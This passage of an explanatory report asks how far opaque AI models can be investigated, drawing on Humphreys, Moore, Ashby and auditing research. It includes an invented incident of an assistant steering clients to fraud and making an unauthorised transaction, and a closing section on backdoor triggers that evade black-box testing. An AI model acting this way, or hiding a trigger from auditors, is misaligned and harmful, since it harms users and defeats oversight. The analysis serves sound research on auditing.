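# Whether AI models that are hard to interpret can still be investigated

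## What it means to interpret a model and to investigate one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that nobody chose by hand. Engineers write the code that does the arithmetic and the code that automatically adjusts the numbers using a very large body of examples. Chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins all work this way. People often call such systems opaque, or "black boxes", because no person designed the finished computation. But people often establish facts about a computation they can't follow, so it is a mistake to infer from this opacity that nobody can find out what the systems will do or why. How much people can find out about AI models is partly an empirical question.

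### Where the numbers come from

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Under that rule, a unit that receives the numbers 2 and 3 and has the weights 0.5 and −0.2 computes 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and passes 0.4 on to the next layer. Intermediate values like this 0.4 are called activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next, and the network uses them to compute the activations for each input.

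Training usually starts from more or less random weights. For each example, the training program measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, the first layers of an image network may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers to faces or whole objects, even though nobody programmed the network to detect these features.

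A language model's training examples are mostly text, and its output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Many recent models also write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not reflect what determines the answer, so an investigator cannot assume it is a record of the computation.

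Anyone who holds the file of weights can see all of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers have the complete formal specification of the thing they study and still do not understand it. Researchers can compute its output for any input, repeat any experiment exactly and alter any number at any point. A person could check one step of the arithmetic with a pencil and learn that 0.4 times 1.7 is 0.68, but no label on the weight explains what the multiplication is for. An explanation would have to use larger units, such as "this part tracks whether the sentence is a question", and these are generally not single neurons or weights. Researchers have to posit such units and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

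Ayonrinde and Jaburi also tie understanding to compression. On this view, a good explanation is much shorter than the thing it explains, yet still lets a person reconstruct or predict it. The full list of a network's multiplications predicts every output and shortens nothing, which is why a person can have all of it and be none the wiser. (Shortness alone won't do either, as they concede: a zip file is shorter than the original and no more enlightening.)

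### Two properties that come apart

In this report, interpretability means how far a person can follow and describe, in terms they understand, the computation that produces a model's outputs. It is a property that models have to different degrees, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the word for the field of research that tries to produce such understanding. Investigability means how far investigators can answer definite questions about a model by testing, measurement, experiment or proof, whether or not anyone can follow its computation. "Investigability" is not an established term in the literature.

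The gap between interpreting something and investigating it has long been familiar in medicine. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because controlled trials have shown that it makes relapse less likely. They know roughly what concentration in the blood helps and what concentration is toxic, but how lithium works in the brain is still disputed. So they can give a patient a well-founded answer about whether it will probably help, and at what dose, without being able to explain what it does to the patient's nerve cells. But because they don't know the mechanism, they can't use it to reason about patients unlike any in the trials, and may need another trial.

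A model can also be easy to interpret but hard to investigate. A lender might decide on loans using a three-line rule that any clerk could follow, but keep the rule secret and not let outsiders submit test applications. Outsiders could then investigate almost nothing about the rule, even though they would easily understand it if they saw it.

How well a model can be investigated depends a good deal on the question and on who is asking, so it would be a mistake to look for a single score for each model. Anyone with an account can check in a minute whether a chatbot refuses a particular request, but it is harder to find out whether any wording would make it comply.

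### Why intervening beats watching

Suppose a researcher notices that a certain pattern of activations appears whenever the prompt is in French. She trains a small separate program, called a probe, to identify the language from the activations, and it is right nearly every time. This doesn't show that the network uses the pattern to choose the language of its reply, because the pattern could be a by-product with no effect on later computation. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between information that one can read from activations and information that the computation causally uses, and likens confusing the two to the "dead salmon effect". The effect is named after a brain-scanning study in which uncorrected statistics appeared to show brain activity in a dead fish.

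The investigator could learn more from a perturbation experiment, in which she deliberately changes an input, an activation, a weight or the training data and measures how the output changes. Here she could erase the pattern while the network processes a French prompt. The effect of the edit is the average of p′(x) − p(x) over her prompts, where p(x) is the probability of a French reply to prompt x in the untouched network and p′(x) is the same probability after the edit. If the average probability drops from 0.95 to 0.30, the pattern contributed to the French replies. If it stays at 0.95, either the pattern did not contribute or some other part of the network carries the same information, and she would need further experiments to tell which.

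Editing the pattern supports a causal claim because it separates the pattern from its usual causes. In observation alone, the pattern and the French reply may occur together only because the French prompt produces both. When the researcher sets the pattern herself and keeps the prompt and weights the same, any difference in the output must come from the edit.

A researcher can run a network twice on the same input, changing one number inside it the second time, and compare the results. Drug trials need large groups and random assignment to approximate this comparison, because no patient can both take the pill and not take it. In this respect, even an unintelligible network is a far better experimental subject than a patient, at least for someone with direct access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists obstacles to exact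 repetition in commercial systems: random sampling of outputs, changing document stores, hidden routing between models, and provider updates.

Interventions are also part of what it means for activations to represent something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting a proposal by Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions. The activations must carry information about the property; removing that information must make the network worse at its task; and adding it when an input lacks the property must predictably make the network more likely to treat the input as having it. A probe can establish only the first condition, and the other two require intervening on the activations.

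Even then, the result supports only a limited claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that causal interpretations in this field often go beyond the evidence. On its account, an intervention supports a claim about how an edit changes a chosen measure over a set of prompts. It does not by itself support the same claim about other prompts, and erasing the French pattern does not explain how the network handles language.

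### Four things "we cannot know" may refer to

Someone who says that we cannot know what a model will do, or why, might have any of at least four obstacles in mind. We can tell them apart by asking what would remove each one.

One kind of obstacle is mathematical impossibility, where a proof shows that no procedure of a stated kind can answer the question. For example, two programs might both double any number, one by adding the number to itself and the other by multiplying it by two. No list of inputs and outputs, however long, can show which program is which, so extra time or money for such tests would not help. But the proof covers only tests from outside, and reading the code would distinguish the two programs. So when someone cites an impossibility result, it matters which methods the result rules out and whether a real investigator has others. An obstacle is a limit in principle only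 if no amount of access, time or method can remove it.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation an investigation needs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an AI system has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it completely by trying them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different prompts of just ten tokens, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^30 years. Trying every prompt would give the right answer, but nobody can do it. However, the computation needed depends on the method as well as the question. An argument that covers a whole range of inputs in one step can remove the need to test each one.

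Investigators may also lack the right concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the concepts in a machine's computation only partly overlap with those of a human interpreter. People may be able to learn some of the missing concepts with effort, but others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, would be impossible to translate into human terms. Whether real networks depend on any alien concepts is unknown. The weaker version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hopeful conjecture is that humans can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such systems, but they say they offer no argument for it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys raises the same worry more generally with his claim that some computations are opaque in essence. For now, "we cannot know" in this sense may mean only that nobody has had the right idea yet. Missing concepts hurt interpretability more than investigability, since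 the lithium trials did not need a theory of how lithium works, but they still limit investigation because nobody can test for a property that they have no way to specify.

An investigation can also be blocked because whoever holds the model refuses access, even if the question could be answered easily with concepts that everyone has. Permission would remove this obstacle, so it isn't evidence about the nature of neural networks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that outsiders' access to the leading models "remains dependent on developer discretion" and is often limited to sending queries. Outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of the training. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026),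 developers' reasons include possible leaks of proprietary information and the demands on staff time, and safeguards familiar from other industries could probably deal with both.

The cases below are grouped by which of these four obstacles they involved. Often there was more than one, and a developer's refusal in particular can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from a technical limit.

### Levels of access

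Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing, and added "outside-the-box" for material surrounding a model. They were thinking of auditors, who are people or organizations independent of the developer that test claims about a model.

| Access level | What the investigator can reach | A question it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing more | Does the model still refuse this request when someone rewords it? |
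| Grey-box | The above, plus some internal information, such as output probabilities, selected activations or a chain of thought | How close did the model come to giving a different answer? |
| White-box | All weights and activations and the architecture, with the ability to alter them | Does the answer change if one erases this internal pattern? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, documents, internal test results, staff | Did the test questions already appear in the training data? |

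Brundage and colleagues note that the first three levels are cumulative. Outside-the-box access is separate, since an auditor could read every internal document without querying the model. The level of access also determines which perturbation experiments are possible. Anyone can change an input, but editing arbitrary activations or weights requires white-box access, and retraining on changed data requires the data, the code and a lot of computing power. How much the extra access improves auditors' findings has to be measured, as it was in the hidden-objective audits.

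Other authors define these categories differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as white-box but typically leaves out the training data. Charnock and colleagues say a chain of thought sometimes accompanies black-box access, and they consider the model itself, information about it and the time allowed for the work separately. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put training data under white-box access and use "grey-box" for what a business has on its own machines when it deploys someone else's model: logs, prompts, document stores and records of the system's actions. Which definition is right matters little, but the same term in two reports may describe quite different evidence. This report uses the table's scheme from here on.

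Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show why it is useful to state the investigator's position. A financial firm deploys an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can search its logs for a malicious prompt or a corrupted document, but it cannot inspect the model's internals. The company that made the model can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator arriving later has only the outputs and must infer a cause from the assistant's behaviour, with less confidence.

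## Humphreys's claim that some computations are opaque in essence

Some opacity comes from limited access, as when a regulator can see only a model's outputs. The philosopher Paul Humphreys described another kind, which better access would not remove. He was writing about computer simulations, which scientists use when nobody can solve their equations on paper, but his argument seems to apply at least as well to neural networks. It does not prove that AI models are beyond investigation, though it is easy to read it that way.

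### Two definitions and 254 years of reading

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined a weaker and a stronger form of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a given time if X does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all, however diligently X studies the process. A colleague's short program is opaque only in the weaker sense to a programmer who hasn't yet read it, because she could understand it after an hour's reading.

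Humphreys did not define "epistemically relevant", but he wrote that what counts depends on the kind of process. His example was a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to count.

Trained networks meet the stronger definition only if the relevant elements include the weights, or the separate steps of arithmetic, and there are too many of these for any human to know. The second claim is easy to defend. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 8 billion weights, so a person reading one per second without sleeping would need about 254 years to read them all. The model uses nearly all of them each time it produces a token, so following the computation for one token by hand, at one multiplication per second, would take roughly another 254 years.

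A thousand people reading in shifts could get through the weights in about three months, but each would know only a thousandth of the total. Humphreys meant his claim to cover real groups as well as real individuals. He called it a "philosophical fantasy" to say that people could in principle work out everything in a simulation without a computer. So the impossibility he had in mind comes from the limits of real investigators rather than from mathematics, and a reader who lived a million years would not face it.

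Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies Humphreys's idea to deep neural networks. Duede adds that size is only part of the problem, because in general nobody can translate the weights into statements about what the network models. So if weights are among the relevant elements, large networks are opaque in essence to every human.

### "Not all" is not "none"

If a network is essentially opaque to someone, that person cannot know every relevant element of it. This alone does not imply that the person can answer no questions about the network. That conclusion needs the further premise that answering any question about a system requires knowing every relevant element of it.

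The argument is valid with that premise, but the premise is false. A user who knows none of a chatbot's weights can still find out whether capital letters change its answer to a question by typing the question both ways.

The pessimist also treats being unable to know all the elements together as if it meant being unable to know any particular one. Nobody can read every book in a national library, but a reader can read any particular book, count the books on whaling, or draw a thousand titles at random to estimate what share of the collection is in Latin. Similarly, a researcher can look up any of the 8 billion weights in a moment, and she can have a computer summarise all of them without reading any herself.

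Humphreys noted in a footnote that one could also define partial and full opacity, and he left that to the reader. On the obvious definition, a process is fully opaque to X if X knows none of its relevant elements. Anyone who infers complete ignorance from essential opacity is treating "essentially" as if it meant "fully". Humphreys did not draw this inference. According to the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), he saw about thirty years ago that a network could be inscrutable and still be useful for gaining knowledge.

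A more careful pessimist would claim only that some questions require complete knowledge. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a model will ever recommend a lethal dose. Even after a million reassuring tests, some unexamined part of the network might produce that answer on an untried prompt. This argument is much stronger because the question is about every input, but it also requires that there be no faster way to answer the question than examining the elements one by one. Sometimes a proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once, though mathematical hardness results limit how far such proofs can go. The pessimist therefore has to make the case separately for each question.

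People can often determine whether a method is reliable without examining its inner workings. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, consider the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes whose sparse data fit many different images, so astronomers need algorithms to reconstruct one. They argue that astronomers could trust an opaque machine-learning method for this work as long as other methods provide independent checks on the results. A user can similarly check a chatbot's arithmetic with a calculator, but she has no such check when she asks for something that no other method can provide. Doboszewski and Elder also describe a case in which opacity does harm. Astronomers don't fully understand the simulations they use to model the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and a learning method that relied on those simulations would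 have the same problem.

Duede describes a case in which mathematicians used an opaque network to help them reach a finding. They suspected a link between the geometric properties of knots and an algebraic property called the signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent by chance. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each geometric input and found that the network relied mostly on three of them, which led them to a conjecture. They had answered a definite question about the network (which inputs does it depend on?) without following its computation, and they could justify their eventual finding without relying on the network.

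### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

The 254-year figure is based on weights, which are probably not the elements that matter most. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, accepts Humphreys's definition and stresses that it makes opacity relative to an agent. On his account, an element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain some other element or the output, and different agents need different explanations. In his example of software that estimates the risk of a loan, a bank teller has to know what sort of value goes in the income field and that the risk score is the number to pass on. An engineer who maintains the software has to know which internal variables connect the income value to the risk score. These variables may not be individual weights, so she might memorise every weight and still be unable to explain a decision.

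This weakens the argument from size, since a few hundred higher-level elements might be enough for an explanation. But a given network may not have such a short list. And the fact that someone needs to know little about a system doesn't show that anyone knows much about it. The loan software might be transparent to the teller for his purposes and still treat some applicants unfairly in a way that neither he nor the engineer has noticed.

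Zednik also reads the "impossible" in Humphreys's stronger definition as practical, meaning that it depends on the agent's time, money and computing power. Better techniques would then reduce what is impossible, although Zednik allows that some systems may stay opaque even to the best ones. This reading fits Humphreys's impatience with arguments about what people could do in principle. It fits his wording less well, because he tied essential opacity to the nature of the agent. A human lifespan is arguably part of human nature, but a research budget isn't, so it would be odd to call opacity essential if more funding could remove it.

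Zednik asks who lacks knowledge of a system, while Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge they might lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and input data. *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* reports Creel's view that a system can have any one of these without the others.

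Trained networks show why the separation is useful. Engineers know the learning algorithm because they wrote the program that adjusts the weights, but nobody wrote the algorithm that the network ends up with. Duede concludes that networks lack both functional and structural transparency with respect to that learned algorithm. Yet someone who has the weights can record every activation in a particular run, so the run can be almost completely transparent even when nobody can state the rule the network follows. Calling the network "opaque" without qualification leaves out this transparency of the run, which makes experiments possible.

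Creel raises two objections to Humphreys. First, he described some computations as too fast for people to follow, but even the simplest sum on a modern computer is too fast for that, and a person can examine it afterwards. This objection doesn't address complexity, which is the main difficulty in a model with 8 billion weights. Second, in a 2004 book he proposed that we stop insisting on transparency where it is unattainable and improve models by trial and error instead. Creel thinks this gives up too much, because scientists often can't tell a discovery from an error introduced by the computation without some view of the process. She mentions physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, whose algorithms discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. If a learned algorithm discards the wrong ones, the collisions that would have revealed the mistake are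 gone, so in this case a failure of interpretation also makes investigation harder.

Kroll (2018) goes further than either of them in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, arguing that software is fundamentally understandable. People build a system for some purpose, he says, and somebody decides it is good enough to use. Others can demand the reasons for that decision and test them. They can study the system through its design and goals, or through its inputs, outputs and effects, and they can always examine its machinery. When the people affected by a system can't understand it, Kroll blames those who control it for choosing not to document it, test it or open it to scrutiny.

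One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that has learned that well-dressed people tend to repay their loans. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower could easily buy some. Proper validation would reject such a model, and reviewers would not have to trace its arithmetic to do so. Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism, and that mathematical limits make some questions about software impossible to answer. He replies that designers can build systems that avoid those limits, and that putting an inadequate system into use is malpractice.

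This is a good case for investigability, but little of it supports interpretability. It works best for software with a definite job. The lender knows what a credit model is for and can test whether it does that, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose to test it against. A company's judgment that its system was fit for use also shows only that the company had reasons, which may have been poor. And Kroll's claim that opacity comes from power rather than complexity explains the ignorance of outsiders much better than that of developers, who have as much power over their own models as anyone could have and still can't fully explain them.

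### Why some opacity may be here to stay

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that the obstacle to understanding lies in training itself. They use "learning opacity" to mean that researchers don't understand how the weights change during training, and they distinguish this from not understanding the finished network's predictions. In their view, training behaves like the complex systems that natural scientists study, and would do so even if researchers had complete access.

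In such systems, a small difference at the start can become a large one later. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula from population biology, x′ = 4x(1 − x), where x is the size of the population in one generation as a fraction of its maximum and x′ is its size in the next. A starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530 in the tenth generation, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. In neural networks, the way engineers draw the random starting weights seems to be what matters. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a network learned its task with one method of drawing them but never settled on a solution with another, although the two methods differed in a single parameter. They admit it is debatable whether this counts as a small change.

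Training also involves feedback. The size of each adjustment to a weight depends on all the other weights, and changing that weight alters later adjustments to the others. Researchers have therefore not found a manageable theory of how individual weights develop in realistic networks, so they run experiments and generalise from the results instead. Finally, training is sensitive to its data. In one study that Stein and Raidl cite, a change to a single training image, invisible to the eye, altered the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Even the order in which a network sees its examples can affect how fast and how well it learns.

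Stein and Raidl conclude that these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. But they grant that researchers have full access to the process and can run it and watch. Researchers cannot anticipate, even roughly, what a choice will lead to before they try it. Similarly, hardly anyone could guess the tenth value of the population formula, though anyone with a calculator can find it in a minute.

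The argument mainly implies a limit on interpretation, especially the interpretation of training. Investigators can test what a finished network does without knowing how training produced it. But the limit extends to investigation when the questions are about training itself. If nobody can work out the effect of a change in the data, someone has to train the network again to see it, which is slow and very expensive for a large language model. A researcher can retrain a small image classifier hundreds of times but may not be able to retrain a leading chatbot even once. The nature of training makes these repetitions necessary, but the obstacle to running them is cost.

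Humphreys later described another kind of opacity, which concerns what a network represents. He called it representational opacity (Ratti, 2026, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*). In a traditional scientific model, most variables stand for something specific, such as a temperature or a population. In a deep network, many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps represent many features. Humphreys thought some of these features might correspond to aspects of reality that people are not used to and perhaps cannot interpret. In a paper with Rafael Alvarado, he asked whether some of them are permanently unknowable.

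Ratti replies that this opacity hinders some scientific goals but not others. A cancer biologist who wants to explain a tumour has to say which molecules act on which others, and a large network doesn't show her this. If she only wants to sort tumours into types, she can check the network's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti also observes that people choose the data, the measure of success and the problem itself, so much of any machine-learning project is still open to ordinary criticism. That's true, but examining those choices doesn't reveal what is going on inside the network.

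Representational opacity thus mostly limits interpretation, but it also limits investigation when the question is about the representations themselves. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents a certain plan must be able to specify the plan and recognise it in the activations. If the network represents the plan in a way that matches none of her concepts, she may still detect its effect on the outputs, but she won't know what to look for inside the network. Showing that a feature can never be understood is harder than showing that nobody has interpreted it yet, and Humphreys raised permanent unknowability as a question.

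The policy writer Dean Ball argues from a broader claim about complex systems. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compares neural networks to markets and biological evolution. He calls them all emergent orders, which arise without a designer by searching a vast space for whatever works. He expects such systems to be computationally irreducible, a term from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if predicting its result takes as much work as letting it run. On this view, people may trace every step a network takes and never find a general explanation of why it succeeds.

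Ball's comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of any particular network is irreducible, and he presents the consequences as conditional on Wolfram being right. Irreducibility would also be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because running a language model is much faster than waiting for tomorrow's weather. The model computes its next token in a fraction of a second, and investigators can run it as often as they can pay for. The lack of a shortcut would matter most for questions about vast numbers of inputs, or about long chains of actions in a changing environment. Ball writes that researchers can measure everything inside a network precisely and experiment on it. He expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable, but doubts that anyone will make them perfectly explainable.

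He also quotes a more specific worry from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Networks may contain enormous numbers of features that appear only very rarely, and researchers may be unable to pick them out without a breakthrough. Unlike the general argument from emergence, this would directly limit investigation, because researchers can't test for a feature their tools can't detect. The limit applies to present methods, though, since Olah allows that a breakthrough could change this.

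### Whether AI systems are "white boxes"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued nearly the opposite in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They called AI systems white boxes because developers can easily read and alter everything inside them, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training depends on this access because it adjusts the weights directly. Critics replied that developers can read a number without knowing what it means.

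Some people have claimed that researchers know what the numbers mean as well. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and it later told the British Parliament the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that advanced AI threatens human survival, recount the episode in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Leading interpretability researchers contradicted the firm, and one of its partners, who had made the same claim to the Senate, later admitted under questioning that it wasn't true.

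Yudkowsky and Soares answer their title question with "No". They contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence the effect of changing it. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability research in early 2025 was between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would have to be, though nobody has a scale for measuring that. They also think that what people do understand is at the wrong level. If somebody asks how a car's differential lets its two wheels turn at different speeds, an answer about quantum fields could be correct but wouldn't help, because he needs an explanation in terms of gears.

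Belrose and Pope are right about access, at least for people who hold the weights, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right about understanding. The two positions are compatible until someone draws a conclusion about control or safety, which depends largely on how far access can make up for missing understanding. An example that Yudkowsky and Soares admire suggests that it sometimes can. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked the 8-billion-weight Llama model which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, and it chose 9.11. They found that some of the most strongly activated places in the network usually responded to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

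They had found a cause of the mistake without spending 254 years on the weights. It was one mistake in one small model, and as Yudkowsky and Soares remark, fixing a similar mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial. The example shows that people can answer at least one "why" question about a network before anyone understands the whole of it, but not that the same approach would uncover a fault that nobody had already noticed in the outputs.

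### How far the comparison with biology goes

Yudkowsky and Soares call interpretability researchers the biochemists of AI. The comparison is natural because biologists also study intricate things that no engineer designed. They have learned a great deal about cells without knowing the position of every molecule, and medicine depends on what they have learned, so essential opacity does not rule out knowledge.

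Experiments on neural networks can be much better controlled than experiments on organisms. A geneticist may study a gene by breeding mice without it, but these mice differ from others in other small ways too, and their bodies may have compensated for the missing gene as they grew. A researcher who changes one number in an exact copy of a trained network avoids both problems. If the result puzzles her, she can restore the number and change another. She can repeat this thousands of times in an afternoon without making any animal suffer.

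Despite these advantages, Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that biologists understand living things better than AI researchers understand their models. They attribute this partly to biology's age and funding, and suggest that it is also a sign of how hard the problem is. Complete records of a system aren't enough to explain it, as neuroscientists found when they tried their methods on a microprocessor. Biologists also benefit from common descent. The human version of a gene that controls cell division works in yeast, so studying yeast can teach them something about people. Networks with similar designs and training data may also resemble each other, but developers replace their models every few months, and researchers have to check whether their findings still hold for each new one.

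## Moore's sealed machines: what tests from outside can settle

Most people who investigate a commercial AI model can only send it inputs and read its outputs, whereas biologists can cut open the organisms they study. In 1956, Edward Moore and W. Ross Ashby each worked out what someone in that position can and cannot learn. Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proved theorems about idealised machines in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. Ashby, director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, wrote a chapter on the black box in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and hoped that such methods would help doctors treat patients.

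### The bomb-sight and the protocol

Ashby took the problem from electrical engineering. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. The engineer could apply voltages to the input terminals and watch the output terminals. Ashby called the record of inputs and outputs over time a protocol. Once the engineer has chosen which inputs to use and which outputs to watch, he can learn only what can be obtained by rearranging the protocol.

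In one of Ashby's examples, the input has two settings, α and β, and the output has four possible readings, f, g, h and j. His protocol covers seventeen moments, so it contains sixteen steps from one reading to the next. Every combination of setting and reading that occurred more than once had the same result each time. For example, f always followed j when the setting was α, and h always followed f when the setting was β. The experimenter can therefore write down a table of rules and use it to predict what the box will do.

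The table is missing one of the eight possible combinations, reading g with setting β. The reading g occurred only at the start, when the setting was α, and none of the observed rules leads back to it, so the experimenter cannot find out what β would have done at g. Ashby called such states inaccessible. One of his examples is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. A psychologist whose rat has learned the maze can at least use a new rat, and an investigator may be able to start a fresh copy of an AI model.

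Even a complete table does not determine the mechanism inside a machine. Ashby described a heavy wheel, driven through a spring, that turns in a trough of liquid, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If an engineer matches the components correctly and covers the middle of each device, nobody can tell the two apart from outside. The same was true of the two programs that double a number in different ways.

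### Moore's three results

For most of the chapter, Ashby's experimenter can read the whole state of the box from its dials. Moore studied machines that display less than this. A finite-state machine has a finite number of internal states. Its present state determines what it displays and, together with the input, determines its next state. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push then lets one person through and locks it again.

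Moore first showed that an experimenter may be unable to work out which state a machine started in, even if she knows all its rules. His example machine has four states, here called A to D, and accepts the inputs 0 and 1.

| State | Display | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

If the display shows 0 at the start, the machine is in A, B or C, and she has to press something to find out which. If she presses 0, both A and C lead to D, and nothing she does afterwards can separate them. If she presses 1, both A and B lead to C, and she can no longer separate those two. For any two of the states there is a test that tells them apart, but either first press makes one pair impossible to separate. Moore compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

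She can avoid this difficulty if she has two copies of the machine in the same starting state. She presses 0 on one and 1 on the other. The two displays then read 1 and 0 if the machines started in A, 0 and 0 if they started in B, and 1 and 1 if they started in C. People who test chatbots can usually do the same, since they can open as many new conversations as they like.

People testing a model from outside may be unable to see part of its state, for instance if the service keeps notes from earlier conversations. Ashby imagined two observers who disagree about whether a box has a memory. One can see a component that the other can't, and he predicts the box's behavior from that component's present condition. The other has to refer to something that happened earlier, so he concludes that the box has a memory. Ashby thought neither was wrong, because they were describing different sets of variables.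 Similarly, a user who can't see a chatbot's notes may still be able to predict its answers from what he told it last week.

Moore's second result is more serious for anyone who relies on testing. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given exactly the same results, though some further test would tell the two apart. If the experiment lasted 10,000 steps, the other machine could use a counter to imitate the original for 10,000 steps and then do something else. A longer experiment doesn't help, because there is always another machine with a longer counter. So nobody can identify a completely unknown machine by testing it from outside.

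But a counter needs extra states, and Moore's third result is that an investigator can identify the machine after learning how many states it can have. With seven states, ten inputs and two possible displays, there are about 10^61 different tables. That list is finite, and if two machines on it behave differently, some finite sequence of inputs will make them produce different displays. Enough tests will therefore eliminate every wrong candidate. Moore had to assume that the machine can get from any state to any other, which rules out losses like that of Ashby's reading g. The tests also identify only the machine's behaviour, so they can't distinguish the wheel from the circuit.

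AI models fall under the third result because they run on computers with finite memory. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and accepts texts of up to 131,072 tokens. If its state is the text so far, the number of possible states is finite, but that number has about 670,000 digits. Moore's theorem about unknown machines therefore doesn't rule out identifying what such a model does through black-box testing, but the testing would take too long to be practical.

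### A lock with a million combinations

Moore used a combination lock to show why testing can take so long. A lock with ten symbols that opens after the right six in a row needs only seven states, one for each number of correct symbols entered so far, from none to six. A wrong symbol sends it back to the beginning, and the display changes only when the lock opens.

There are a million (10^6) sequences of six symbols. At one per second, trying them all would take about eleven and a half days, and finding the right one would take about half that on average. Each failure rules out only one sequence, because the lock behaves the same way whether five symbols were right or none. If the lock clicked after every correct symbol, the symbols could be found one at a time in at most sixty attempts.

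The same kind of search is hopeless with a language model's vocabulary. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret sequence of tokens, and a tester can try a billion sequences a second.

| Length of the secret sequence | Possibilities with ten symbols | Possibilities with 128,256 tokens | Time to try all the token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 16 seconds |
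| 3 | 1,000 | 2.1 × 10^15 | 24 days |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.7 × 10^20 | about 8,600 years |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 4.5 × 10^30 | about 140 trillion years |

This is a worst case. Many faults in real models appear with a wide range of wordings, so testers often find them quickly. A tester with grey-box access to output probabilities may also see the probability of the bad answer rise as her prompt gets closer to one that triggers it. But this isn't guaranteed, and a person who hides a trigger on purpose has every reason to prevent it.

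### Asking whether a guess is right

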